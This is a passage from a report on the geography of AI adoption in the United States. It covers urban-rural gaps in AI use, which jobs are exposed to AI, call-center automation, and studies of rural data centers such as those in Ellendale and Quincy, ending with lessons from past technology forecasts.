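*Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of working-age people who use AI in each US county, based on Microsoft's anonymized records of activity on the main AI services. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* (2026) gives averages of 32.9 percent in metropolitan counties, 21.7 percent in micropolitan counties and 16.2 percent in the rest, which Microsoft calls rural. The usual definition of rural also includes micropolitan counties, which official statistics count as nonmetropolitan. By that definition, rural use is between a half and two-thirds of metropolitan use, so the headline that city people use AI twice as much as rural people somewhat overstates the gap.

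The figures for single counties are less certain. Many counties have too few users for a reliable count, so Misra and her coauthors used a statistical model that also uses data from neighboring counties. This steadies the estimates but makes neighbors look more alike than they are. The model could therefore hide exceptions that interest people who favor the selective-growth explanation, such as a remote town that adopted AI unusually fast but is surrounded by farming counties.

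Poor connections probably account for little of the gap in AI use between rural and metropolitan areas, since rural households are now almost as likely as metropolitan ones to subscribe to broadband. If connected households used AI at the same rate everywhere, about 31 percent of people in the most rural counties would use it, almost twice the actual share.

Age seems to matter more. Microsoft found that use averaged 28.6 percent in counties with a high share of residents aged 18 to 24, and 20.3 percent in the others. The five counties with the heaviest use are all college towns (Fortune, 2026). Williamsburg, Virginia, is first at 73.7 percent, and Story County, Iowa, home to Iowa State University, is fifth at 64.2 percent. None of the five contains a big city, so people can take up AI quickly without living in one. But much of students' AI use is for courses, and many students leave when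 they graduate, so heavy use in a college town may bring it few jobs.

Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026) reports that more than half of urban respondents thought AI was likely to act in the public interest, compared with fewer than 40 percent of rural respondents. Distrust could cause low use or result from it, since people who have never tried a tool have little reason to trust it.

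### What people use Claude for in different places

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, publishes an Economic Index based on samples of its users' conversations, which it sorts by the kind of work task they resemble. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, added geography to it. They calculated a usage index for each place:

usage index = share of all Claude use ÷ share of the working-age population

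A place with average use scores 1. In August 2025 Israel scored 7, Singapore about 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. In the US, Washington, D.C., scored 3.82 and Utah 3.78, both higher than California.

People in different places also used Claude for different things. Californians used it unusually often for information technology, Floridians for financial services, and people in Washington for editing documents and career advice. Coding made up more than half of use in India and about a third worldwide. People in countries with low use were more likely to hand over a whole task than to work through it with Claude, even after Appel and her coauthors adjusted for the mix of tasks. One explanation is that the first users in any place are mostly programmers, and other people start using it later.

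AI use is becoming more even across US states but, if anything, less even across countries. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that the top five states' share of use per person fell from 30 percent in August 2025 to 24 percent in February 2026. Their share would be about 10 percent if use were equal everywhere. In January, Anthropic estimated that the states would be level within two to five years, and in March it revised the estimate to five to nine years. The revision is not surprising, because the first estimate projected a single three-month change years ahead. Meanwhile, the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48 percent of population-adjusted use in February, up from 45 percent. In an international review of AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimated that more than 50 percent of the population uses AI in some countries, but probably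 less than 10 percent does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Statewide figures are a poor measure of AI use in rural areas. Suppose a state has 800,000 working-age people in cities and 200,000 in the countryside, and AI use rises from 30 to 40 percent in the cities and from 15 to 17 percent in the countryside. The state goes from 27 to about 35 percent overall and catches up with the leading states, while its urban-rural gap widens from 15 points to 23. Minnesota already has a wide gap, with 28.4 percent of working-age people using AI in metropolitan counties and 13.1 percent in rural ones (Axios, 2026).

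The best predictor of a state's AI use is the kind of work its people do. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) found that the share of workers in computer and mathematical jobs accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation between states, while income was a less clear predictor. This fits the agglomeration explanation, because tech workers cluster in cities, but it doesn't show that being in a city makes people use AI more.

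Adopting AI late may also leave people less skilled at using it. In the February data, conversations succeeded about 4 percentage points more often for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for newer users, after Anthropic adjusted for task, model and country. If practice explains this gap, places that started early will stay ahead for a while. But the early users may have been more skilled to begin with, those who got poor results have probably stopped using Claude, and Anthropic relied on Claude to judge which conversations succeeded.

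All these figures cover one company's product, whose users are far from typical. In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying them and linked about 9,700 replies to records of use. In the latest edition, from June, Anthropic (2026) reported that roughly 30 percent of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of American workers, and that only 12 percent were women. Construction and transportation workers, who are common in rural counties, were underrepresented. The geographic figures also leave out the use of Claude in other companies' software, where most of the automation happens.

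### Which businesses use AI

Official surveys of businesses don't rely on one company's customers. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 percent of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The survey samples about 1.2 million businesses, but according to a presentation at the National Academies, the bureau publishes the results by state, industry, firm size and the 25 largest metropolitan areas, with no rural category. The survey also leaves out farms.

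Changing a survey's wording can double the measured rate of AI use. Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, reports that about 10 percent of businesses said they used AI in late 2025, when the bureau asked only about using it to produce goods or services. The share rose to 20 percent in early 2026, after the bureau began asking about use in any business function. Comparisons between places are therefore reliable only when they use the same survey and the same wording.

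AI use depends heavily on industry, and a region's size alone evidently doesn't determine it. Nearly 40 percent of firms in information and professional services used AI, compared with under 10 percent in agriculture, transportation, construction, and hotels and restaurants. Garcia Luna puts use at 20 percent of firms in Minnesota and about 18 percent on average across Minnesota, Montana and the Dakotas, which implies about 17 percent for Montana and the Dakotas. LendingTree, a loan marketplace that tabulated the same survey, found 30.6 percent in metropolitan Seattle but only 12.4 percent in metropolitan Riverside, California, which has millions of people and many warehouses. Riverside's firms were less likely to use AI than firms in Montana and the Dakotas. Vermont, one of the most rural states, had the lowest rate, at 9.3 percent.

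The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Firms in Focus* (2026) reports AI use separately for rural and urban firms with 1 to 499 employees, which the regional banks surveyed from September to November 2025. Of 648 rural firms, 216 (33 percent) used AI, compared with 2,015 of 4,600 urban firms (44 percent). About 46 percent of the rural firms and 34 percent of the urban ones had no plans to use it. These figures are not weighted to make the sample resemble the country's firms, so the percentages are approximate.

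By this measure the gap is much narrower than in Microsoft's estimates, partly because the Federal Reserve Banks counted a firm as a user if even one employee used AI for work. A 20-person feed supplier whose manager drafts e-mails with a chatbot counts the same as a 20-person design studio where everyone uses one all day. Rural firms could therefore be almost as likely as other firms to use AI but use it much less.

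### Which places have exposed jobs

A place's exposure to AI depends mostly on its mix of jobs. Researchers score each occupation by the share of its tasks that AI could do, then average the scores over the jobs in a place. Suppose AI could do 60 percent of the tasks in office and professional jobs and 10 percent of those in other jobs. Exposure would be 35 percent in a large city where half the jobs are office and professional, about 28 percent in a small city where 35 percent are, and 20 percent in a rural county where 20 percent are.

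Published estimates show the same pattern. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 OECD report estimating that about 32 percent of urban workers and 21 percent of rural workers in richer countries are exposed to AI. These figures do not separate small cities from large ones, so the best guide for small cities is Microsoft's estimate of AI use there, which falls between its estimates for big cities and the open country.

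| Measurement | Metropolitan or urban | Small cities | Rural | Rural as a share of urban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working-age people who use AI (Microsoft) | 32.9% | 21.7% | 16.2% | 49% |
| The same, Minnesota only (Axios) | 28.4% | Not separate | 13.1% | 46% |
| Small firms that use AI (Federal Reserve Banks) | 44% | Not separate | 33% | 76% |
| Workers exposed to generative AI (OECD, in Tran and colleagues) | 32% | Not separate | 21% | 66% |

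If people used AI in proportion to their exposure, rural use would be about 22 percent instead of 16. Differences in job mix could then account for about two-thirds of the gap in the first row. This estimate is rough because the OECD data cover many countries and an earlier year, but it suggests that rural areas lag mainly because they have less office work.

High exposure to AI can lead to more jobs or fewer. Suppose a city accounting firm has ten bookkeepers, each with 20 clients, and AI lets each of them handle 40. The firm now needs only five bookkeepers for its 200 clients. If it cuts its prices and attracts 200 more clients, it needs all ten. If it attracts 80 more, it needs seven.

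A small-town firm with five bookkeepers and 100 clients may already serve nearly every business in the area, so it would have to find customers elsewhere or shrink to three people. The city firm may also try to win its clients, and the town firm could try to win the city firm's clients because its rent is lower. Exposure scores are the same in all these cases.

A rural county can also gain from AI that does work nobody there is employed to do. A machine shop with no patent lawyer nearby might get a first draft of a patent application from a chatbot, which would weaken one of the advantages of being in a city. Exposure measures miss this because they include only the tasks of people who already work in the county.

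A place with low exposure to AI can still be exposed to other kinds of automation. Tran and colleagues distinguish AI, which mostly affects office and analytical work, from industrial robots and other automation of routine tasks, which are relatively more common outside cities. Exposure scores also go out of date. An index built in 2024 reflects what models could do then, and today's models can complete many tasks that would take a skilled person a day. An average score also doesn't show how many of a small town's exposed jobs belong to one employer, which matters more to the town than the average.

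### Call centers and back offices

Cheap long-distance calls let companies answer customers from almost anywhere, and from the 1980s some moved call centers and billing offices to places with lower wages and rents. In the 1990s the Canadian province of New Brunswick, which has no large city, recruited call centers by advertising its modern telephone network and its many workers who spoke both English and French. This is one of the few cases in which office employers followed a new network, as forecasters had predicted. Telephone networks later let many companies move this work to India and the Philippines.

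These jobs are now among the most exposed to AI. Anthropic's March 2026 edition reports that companies were using Claude for a high share of customer service representatives' tasks, such as answering questions about payments and bills, with little human involvement. Claude also did well at data entry keyers' work in the January edition, which counted only tasks that Claude completed successfully. Office and administrative tasks, including processing documents, sorting e-mail and scheduling, made up 13 percent of business use in November 2025, up 3 percentage points from August.

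Appel and her coauthors found that companies delegated the whole task in 77 percent of business use, compared with about half of use in the ordinary Claude app. The business share had fallen sharply by February 2026, as programmers moved more of their coding to the business service. Anthropic does not divide its worldwide figures on business use by place, so they don't show whether a bank in New York is automating the work of its own staff or that of a center in a small town.

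A rural county can lose a larger share of its jobs than a city even if AI replaces the same share of call-center work in both. Suppose the county has 5,000 jobs, 400 of them in a call center, and the city has 500,000 jobs, 10,000 of them in call centers. If AI takes over 60 percent of the calls and the number of calls stays the same, the county loses 240 jobs, or 4.8 percent of its total, and the city loses 6,000, or 1.2 percent. The county's percentage loss would be four times the city's even if its average exposure to AI were lower. Its shops and clinic would then lose customers, the reverse of the last step in the forecasters' chain.

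The company might also close the rural center, because 160 people are too few to justify the building. Or it might close the city center, because the remaining calls are the hard ones and the rural staff are cheaper and more experienced. Local businesses also use AI for work that someone nearby might have done. Fortune describes a small firm whose AI receptionist handles 15 calls an hour and saves the owner money.

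The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment by county and industry, including a category that covers contact centers. Researchers could use this data to compare rural counties that had a large center in 2022 with similar counties that did not. However, the bureau withholds figures when one employer dominates an industry in a county, which is common in small places, and it counts a bank's own call center as banking. Economists with access to the confidential records could make a much better comparison.

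### Changes in jobs and pay

In the Census Bureau survey results that Garcia Luna describes, about 96 percent of American firms that use AI said it had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, and the rest split evenly between increases and decreases. About 10 percent said AI was doing tasks that employees used to do. A firm that decided not to hire because of AI would also report no change, so the survey could miss much of the effect on young people looking for a first job. The results have no rural breakdown.

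Tran and colleagues give three reasons why the same exposure to AI might hurt rural workers more than urban ones. Workers who lose a job in a small labor market have fewer vacancies to choose from. New kinds of work, which help make up for the tasks machines take over, tend to appear in cities. Rural areas also have weaker digital networks and fewer people with the skills to benefit from AI. All three reasons are plausible, and the first two follow from the advantages of matching and learning that economists find in cities.

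But the paper assumes these reasons without estimating them. Its equations contain a single indicator for whether a region is urban, which would capture any difference between city and country, such as schooling or the age of the workforce. None of the equations measures how long displaced workers take to find jobs or where new kinds of work appear.

The paper uses data on 120 regions over six years, which it calls an "illustrative calibration", and it names no country. Its results therefore demonstrate a method and are not evidence about actual places. The paper also reports tests of whether the regions were already on different paths, but lists completing such tests as future work.

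Even taken at face value, the results do not support the claim that exposure to AI reduces employment more in rural areas. Automation of routine work does have a larger effect there, with an equal rise in exposure reducing employment by 0.21 units in rural regions and 0.13 in urban ones. For AI, the link with employment is close to zero in both types of region, and wages rise with exposure, perhaps somewhat more in cities.

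Tran and colleagues acknowledge a contrary finding from real American data. A 2024 International Monetary Fund paper by Huang found that the share of people with jobs fell more between 2010 and 2021 in commuting zones with more AI exposure. The study period ended before ChatGPT's release, so the finding concerns earlier kinds of AI, such as software that recognizes images or makes predictions.

The best evidence on generative AI and location comes from within one city. In *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected almost 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. They used five AI models to rate how exposed each of 1,605 occupations was to generative AI, then averaged the ratings for the jobs advertised in each neighborhood. Exposure was highest in three central business and technology districts. It did not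 spread out much after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, although it rose in a secondary center that the city government has been developing. It stayed low in the outer counties.

Pay moved in a different direction from jobs. Advertised wages fell in highly exposed neighborhoods and held fairly steady in the least exposed ones, so the wage gap between center and edge narrowed. To separate AI from other causes, He and colleagues used a difference-in-differences method. They measured each neighborhood's exposure in 2018, long before ChatGPT, and compared how wages changed after 2022 in more and less exposed neighborhoods. Wages fell by about 14 percent for each additional standard deviation of exposure, roughly the difference between an average neighborhood and one clearly above average. The effect was about 18 percent in 2023 and about 10 percent in 2024, though the 2024 effect could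 have been due to chance.

Other events hit the same neighborhoods at about the same time. The Chinese government tightened its regulation of technology companies in 2021, the property market slumped from 2022, and the pandemic ended. He and colleagues controlled for all three using each neighborhood's mix of industries in 2018, and the estimate hardly changed. They also reassigned the exposure scores to neighborhoods at random 500 times, and only two of the reassignments produced an effect as large.

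That is decent evidence that something specific to exposed neighborhoods lowered pay after 2022, but the evidence that generative AI was the cause is weaker. In the raw figures, wages in highly exposed areas peaked in 2021, a year or more before ChatGPT. The main design has only two earlier comparisons, from 2020 and 2021, with wide margins of error, so it could easily miss a decline that was already under way. A second method, based on industry trends, gave a similar answer but failed its test for earlier differences. He and colleagues prefer two explanations, that AI makes skilled work easier to do and that too many graduates compete for it. In their strictest tests, the results for both had the expected signs but could have been due to chance.

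The data also record the pay employers offered to new hires, not what employees earned. If companies in the center stopped advertising for senior engineers but kept hiring juniors, average advertised pay would fall even if nobody took a pay cut.

Generative AI seemed to narrow the pay gap between the center and the edge of Beijing without moving work outward. People at the edge did not get better jobs or higher wages. The gap narrowed because the center did worse. A similar change between American cities and rural counties would look like progress in income statistics, but rural households would be no richer.

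If graduates' pay in big cities keeps falling, however, those cities may find it harder to attract and keep skilled workers, since the extra pay helps cover the rent. The Beijing data are not enough to tell whether this will happen because, unlike the US data that Card and his coauthors used, they do not follow the same people from job to job. They also end in 2024, when AI models could do much less than they can now.

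## Studies of data centers in rural towns

People in cities use AI more than rural people do and hold more of the office jobs it could change, but the data centers that run AI models are increasingly planned for rural areas. These buildings full of servers also store files and run software for users who may be thousands of miles away. In *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, Seets and Radde (2026) counted more than 1,500 planned American data centers in February 2026. Two-thirds were in rural areas, compared with 13 percent of the roughly 3,000 already operating.

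These figures use the Census Bureau's definition of rural, so a data center in a field outside Atlanta can count as rural even if its county is metropolitan. The planned total also includes sites where a developer is only holding land for later use. Oxford Economics' *Tech companies shift metro strategy for new data centers* reports that the largest companies are choosing more remote places to avoid opposition in big metropolitan areas. But the leading destinations it names, such as Columbus, Ohio, and Abilene, Texas, are all metropolitan. The share of new data centers going to nonmetropolitan counties is probably well below two-thirds.

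### Ellendale and Quincy

Supporters of data centers expect a few very expensive buildings to bring construction work and tax revenue to small towns, whereas earlier forecasters expected a network to bring office workers. NetChoice's *Kentucky Statewide Data Center Report* (2026), from a trade group for technology companies, argues that data centers greatly enlarge the property tax base, pay above-average wages and demand little of schools and social services because few people work in them. On this view, the small staff is an advantage, but a town struggling to keep its school open might want more families with children.

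Bolt (2026), in *An AI Data Center Is Bringing This Forgotten American Town Back*, credits the Polaris Forge campus with bringing jobs, tax revenue and growth to Ellendale, North Dakota. Ellendale's census population fell 19 percent, from 1,394 in 2010 to 1,125 in 2020. At 2.4 people per household, 112 new households would make up that loss, so even a modest staff could change the town considerably if the workers settled there. Some will probably live in Aberdeen, South Dakota, a city of about 28,000 some 40 miles away.

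Official population figures cannot yet confirm the revival because the newest estimates stop in July 2025, before the first AI building opened late that year. The estimates also leave out construction crews who usually live elsewhere, although those crews fill the town's motels and cafés. Employment figures may not help either, because officials often withhold them for small places with one large employer.

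Quincy, Washington, has a much longer record, since Microsoft and Yahoo opened data centers there in 2007. The town is in Grant County, where dams on the Columbia River supply cheap electricity, and several other companies followed. Supporters credit the larger tax base with helping Quincy pay for a new high school and hospital. The town's population grew by about a third in the 2000s, from 5,044 to 6,750. But it had also grown by about a third in the 1990s, before any data center arrived, and growth slowed to 12 percent in the 2010s, when the town had more data centers than ever. Quincy's experience suggests that data centers can help pay for public buildings, but it is weaker evidence that they attract residents.

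### Why data centers go to rural sites

*Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) reports that a large data center campus needs 100 to 500 megawatts of continuous power, about ten times as much as a typical factory. Developers first rule out places that lack enough electricity, fiber-optic lines, suitable land or, for some designs, cooling water, and then compare costs and tax breaks among the rest. A county that already has a high-voltage substation can become a candidate cheaply, while a county without one may wait years for the utility to build it. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) also ranks power first and fiber close behind, and adds cool weather and a low risk of natural disasters.

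Cloud and AI companies such as Amazon, Google and Meta build "hyperscale" campuses for their own computing and will put them in remote places to get cheap land and power. Colocation companies, which rent space to many customers, prefer to be near the network hubs of big cities. In Bahar and Wright's data, the median county with only hyperscale sites had about 36,000 private-sector jobs before the first large one opened, compared with 366,000 in the median colocation county. Fiber networks let companies put computing far from cities, much as the forecasters predicted, but the people who write the software don't have to move with it.

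### What the county keeps

A hyperscale campus typically costs $500 million to $2 billion and employs 50 to 200 people to run it. Meta's campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, just outside Omaha, cost more than $2.5 billion. The project employed over 1,300 construction workers at its peak and has created more than 300 permanent jobs, according to a magazine version of Bahar and Wright's work. That is about $8 million of investment per permanent job.

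Forecasts for new projects show a similar drop in jobs after construction. *Data Centers* (2026), a paper about Brazil, cites an estimate that a 100-megawatt AI data center would support about 12,560 jobs during construction and 1,860 afterward, including jobs at suppliers. Two companies, one of them a data center operator, paid for the estimate.

Such numbers usually come from multiplier models. As *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains, these models add up the jobs at the site, those at its suppliers and those that workers support by spending their pay. The total depends on how much money stays nearby. Suppose the staff earn $10 million a year. If they and everyone they pay spend half their income locally, total local income rises by $20 million. If they spend a fifth locally, it rises by only $12.5 million. A county with few shops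 and contractors is closer to the second case.

Most of the profits also leave the area. A Texas company, Applied Digital, owns the Ellendale buildings. In 2025 CoreWeave, a New Jersey company that rents out AI computing, agreed to lease 400 megawatts there for about 15 years, for a total of about $11 billion. That is roughly $147,000 a year for each of Dickey County's 5,000 or so residents, but nearly all of it will go to lenders, shareholders and suppliers elsewhere. Regional statistics count output where it is produced, so the county's output per person could rise sharply while its households earn little more than before.

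The Brazilian paper argues that people should judge a data center by the jobs its computing makes possible, wherever those jobs are. That is a good reason for a country to want data centers but a weak one for a town to host them, since most of the people who use the computing work in cities.

A county collects money from a data center mainly through property tax. Suppose a county of 5,000 people has $500 million of taxable property and a 1 percent tax rate, which raises $5 million a year. A company builds a $1 billion data center, with $200 million in land and buildings and $800 million in equipment. If the county taxes all of it, revenue triples to $15 million. If it exempts the equipment, it gains $2 million, and if it also forgives 80 percent of the tax on the land and buildings, it gains $400,000. Servers lose value quickly, so even a county that taxes everything will collect less each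 year unless the company keeps replacing them.

Even $2 million a year in tax revenue, enough to run a small clinic, would be worth $400 to each resident of a county of 5,000 people, but only $4 to each resident of a county of 500,000. The tax argument for data centers is therefore strongest in small places, where the benefit to jobs may be weakest. A larger tax base also lowers each household's share of borrowing costs. If bond payments for a new school were $6 million a year, the owner of a $200,000 house would pay $2,400 a year before the data center arrived and $800 after, provided that the county taxed all the property.

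State tax breaks for data centers reduce what counties collect. Since 2018, Georgia has exempted qualifying data centers from state and local sales tax on servers and some construction materials. Virginia's exemption cost an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year.

Companies might have built many of these data centers without state incentives. Bahar and Wright estimated that the incentives equal about 2 percent of construction spending in the median hyperscale county and 62 percent in the median colocation county. Hyperscale companies are the most likely to choose rural sites, and power and land probably matter far more to them. Quincy is a partial exception. Microsoft and Yahoo paused construction there after Washington's attorney general decided in 2007 that data centers did not qualify for an existing tax exemption, and building picked up again after the legislature passed a new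 exemption for rural counties in 2010. Georgia evaluated its own exemption in 2022, before it had any records of its use. A second evaluation in 2025, using records from 34 data centers, produced a significantly different estimate of how much investment the exemption had caused.

### The Georgia Tech study

Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech studied what happened to counties after their first data center opened in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (2026). They used difference in differences, comparing changes in these counties with changes in similar counties that had no data center. They combined records of when facilities began operating with county data on jobs, pay, businesses and electricity prices.

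| Change after the first data center opened | First three years, all counties | Longer term, all counties | Metropolitan counties | Rural counties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +0.9% | +3.5% | +4.1% | No measurable gain |
| Wages | +1.1% | +5% | +5.5% | Negligible |
| Business establishments | +1% | +4.7% | Up | No measurable gain |

Household income rose by 1.9 percent on average and building permits by 16.1 percent. Counties that attracted several data centers within five years gained more than those with only one, and facilities belonging to major technology companies raised wages more than others did. Retail electricity prices rose by about 5 percent after a data center began operating. Yue and Zeng could measure this increase only where a utility's territory was small enough to isolate the effect, and they consider the estimate less certain than their other results.

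Researchers attribute the gap in local benefits between metropolitan and rural counties to agglomeration, the clustering of related businesses in one place. A data center buys work from builders, engineers, equipment suppliers and professional firms. Metropolitan counties already have these businesses, so the work leads to more local hiring and more spending in local shops. According to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, rural facilities often employ fewer than 100 permanent workers and bring in many specialized services from outside the county. Yue concluded that whether a county benefits depends on the facility's location, not its size.

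The rural result is consistent with a data center creating some jobs. If a county with 10,000 jobs gained 80 permanent staff, employment would rise by 0.8 percent, which a comparison of counties could easily miss among normal fluctuations. A gain as large as the metropolitan one would be 410 jobs, which is much harder to miss. Yue and Zeng did find a small fall in rural unemployment. They did not measure whether tax revenue had improved schools or clinics, so their findings do not settle the fiscal argument.

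### Studies that found more, or less

Bahar and Wright reported the opposite pattern in a May 2026 draft. They used synthetic controls to study 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024. After six years, private employment was on average 4.2 percent higher than in the comparison counties. The gain was 5.6 percent in "rural" counties and 3.3 percent in "urban" ones.

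The draft counts a host county as rural if it had fewer private-sector jobs than the median host county. That median was apparently about 100,000 jobs, so a small metropolitan area could easily count as rural. The margins of error are also wide enough that the difference between rural and other host counties could be due to chance. The draft is therefore not good evidence of gains in rural areas.

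Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* revises the main results of the earlier draft. It expands the sample to about 1,500 facilities and compares places that got a data center with places where a company announced one and then canceled it. This is a better comparison, because the canceled sites had also passed the developers' tests for power and land. Over the first decade, employment rose by 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications, but from such a small base that a typical county gained only 100 to 200 jobs. The draft had implied about 4,400 more jobs across the whole private sector in the median host county, a figure that does not appear in the revised summary. The revision found that home prices rose by 2 to 5 percent and that wages did not change, although the draft had found a wage increase of about 3 percent.

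The revision also casts some doubt on Yue and Zeng's larger estimates, because counties that get data centers tend to be growing faster already. Yue and Zeng compared similar counties to reduce this problem, but Alvarez, Argente and colleagues argue in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (2026) that companies also respond to advantages that such matching may miss, including expected growth.

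Alvarez and colleagues used instrumental variables instead. They used each county's distance to long-haul fiber lines and its share of the country's urban college-educated population in 1980, combined with the industry's growth abroad, to predict where data centers would grow. Between 1995 and 2020, a county with about 2.7 times as much cumulative data center revenue had 3.9 percent more jobs. When they compared counties only within the same state, the figure fell to 2.6 percent and could have been due to chance. The graduate share is also a doubtful instrument, because cities with many graduates did well after 1980 for many reasons besides data centers. A revised version of the paper replaces it with measures of terrain and access to fiber, and still finds gains in jobs and wages. Neither version gives separate results for rural counties.

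Hicks, in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, studied all 254 counties in Texas from 2000 to 2024 and found no clear change in information-sector jobs when a data center opened. Employment in nonresidential building construction rose by about 195 jobs per opening. Hicks argues that multiplier models overstate the benefit because they count every new position as a gain, even if the worker would otherwise have had another job in the region.

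| Study | Comparison | Effect on jobs | Rural places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and Zeng | Similar counties without data centers | Up 3.5% in the longer term | No measurable gain |
| Bahar and Wright, May draft | Weighted mix of counties without a large data center | Up 4.2% after six years | Up 5.6%, but many were probably metropolitan |
| Brookings, revised results | Places with canceled projects | About 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county | Not separate |
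| Alvarez and colleagues, first version | Counties less suited to data centers | Up, but unclear within states | Not separate |
| Hicks | Other Texas counties | About 195 construction jobs, no clear change in information jobs | Not separate |

A rural county can reasonably expect a data center to bring jobs at the center itself, some work for local builders and, depending on the deal, tax revenue. No study covered here gives good evidence that other rural employers grow as a result.

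### Objections and replies

Yue and Zeng cite a database of more than 1,200 public actions over data centers since early 2024, including zoning fights and temporary bans. Ahmed Saeed, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, says residents of formerly rural communities in Georgia see higher water and power bills, worse air quality and "very few jobs in return", while large companies get tax benefits. Others object to the noise and the loss of farmland.

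The dispute over electricity prices is the hardest of these to settle. On the PJM power grid, which serves 65 million people in 13 states, power supply costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and data centers accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase, according to Brookings. But *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) found that prices tended to rise less in states that added more data centers. That could be because companies choose states where power is staying cheap.

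A data center can raise or lower other customers' electric bills. Suppose a utility has $100 million a year in fixed costs and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so it charges 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If a data center doubles sales and requires $60 million a year in new equipment, that charge falls to 8 cents, and everyone else's bill goes down. If it requires $140 million, the charge rises to 12 cents. Regulators can prevent the increase by making the data center pay for the equipment it needs.

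Water use depends on the design of the cooling system. In the revised version of their paper, Alvarez and colleagues found that withdrawals for public water supplies rose where data centers grew. Quincy and Microsoft responded to the problem with a plant that treats and reuses cooling water, but a poorer town might not be able to demand one.

Secrecy makes it harder for communities to bargain. Bahar and Wright describe companies that buy sites through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. Kiowa County Press' *The Yonder Report* (2026), a rural news program, argues that the effect on a community depends on who is involved while the company is making its plans. By the time residents learn which company is coming, the county may already have agreed to the tax break.

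Supporters reply that some towns have few better offers, and *Despite the controversy, data centers could be attractive to struggling rural towns* (Morris, 2026) reports that data centers can look more appealing in those places. In the spring of 2026, Maine's legislature passed the first statewide pause on new data centers. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have stopped the $550 million conversion of a closed paper mill in Jay. She supported a pause in principle and signed a separate law that bars data centers from state tax incentives. A data center is easier to justify at a closed mill than on farmland, since the mill employs nobody and the site is already industrial.

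Living near a data center seems to affect people's views less than the intensity of the dispute suggests. Yue and Zeng found more opposition where data centers already operate, but Seets and Radde report that Americans who live near one have about the same views of data centers' effects on jobs, energy costs and the environment as those who don't. Companies tend to build near existing data centers, so people there may have more proposals to oppose.

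### After the builders leave

Construction can look like a lasting revival for years because companies build campuses in phases. In Bahar and Wright's draft, 47 of the 93 counties hosted more than one large facility, so a gain measured six years after the first opening may still include workers building later ones. In the first version of the study by Alvarez and colleagues, the effect on construction jobs was about eight times larger in the comparison ending in 2005 than in the one ending in 2020.

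The data also end too early to cover the AI boom. Hicks's data and those of Bahar and Wright end in 2024, and Alvarez and colleagues' main estimates end in 2020. The AI campuses now under construction are larger than most of the facilities in these studies. They might bring more tax revenue and specialist jobs, or they might need hardly any more staff. Two-thirds of planned sites are in rural areas by the census definition, so researchers will soon have many more cases to study. They could track jobs, school enrollment and tax revenue in rural counties for a decade after the last building opens, and compare the results with those in rural counties where companies canceled projects.

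Researchers could get an earlier answer from Quincy. They could compare Grant County with a synthetic control, a weighted average of similar farming counties that matches its growth before 2007, to see whether its population, incomes and public spending have done better over nearly two decades. Because this is only one county and Quincy had unusually cheap power, a poor result would be more informative than a good one.

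Even a county that gains a lot may come to depend on a single taxpayer. The data center leases in Ellendale run until about 2040, but the chips will probably need replacing several times before then. If demand for computing falls, or the tenant cannot pay, the county could lose much of the tax revenue while still owing money for whatever it built. Using the early revenue to pay off old debts would be safer than opening a new school wing, which would need heating and teachers every year.

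## What past forecasts can say about AI

Researchers will need years to find out whether towns like Ellendale gain much from AI, so current forecasts of AI's regional effects have to rely partly on analogy with earlier technologies. The analogy's reliability depends on whether the old forecasts failed for reasons that still apply and on how closely AI resembles those technologies.

### Errors that forecasters repeated

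The most common error was to mistake what a technology allowed people to do for what they would do. Toffler estimated that 35 to 50 percent of the workers at a Hewlett-Packard plant could do most of their work at home. That estimate concerned tasks and equipment. In 2024–25 about 37 percent of American wage and salary workers could have worked at home, but only about one in ten did so all the time. AI exposure scores also measure what a technology could do, and people who treat them as forecasts of job losses or gains repeat Toffler's mistake.

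Forecasters also considered one effect of a technology and ignored another that worked against it. They counted the meetings that would move to a screen but overlooked the new contacts that would lead to more meetings. They expected that a network could bring work to a town, without considering that Wal-Mart's own network would help it undersell local shops.

Most past forecasts of rural revival left out skills and services. Goldmark studied doctors, schools and entertainment in the Windham region, but later writers such as Gilder wrote as if a fast connection were enough. Hardly anyone gave a date or a measure of success, so no forecast was clearly wrong and the same prediction could return with each new technology.

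Forecasters overestimated the chance of a rural revival because they left out skills, services and opposing effects. People who predict mass layoffs from AI can make similar errors that lead them to be too pessimistic, by assuming that employers will automate whatever they can and by forgetting the jobs that cheaper services create. The record is a reason to distrust forecasts that leave out such factors, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic.

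### How much the record should count

Reference-class forecasting means starting from how often something has happened in similar cases, then adjusting for what is special about the new one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended it because people who plan from the details of their own case tend to be too optimistic. For example, a city estimating the cost of a new rail line would first look up how far over budget other rail lines ran.

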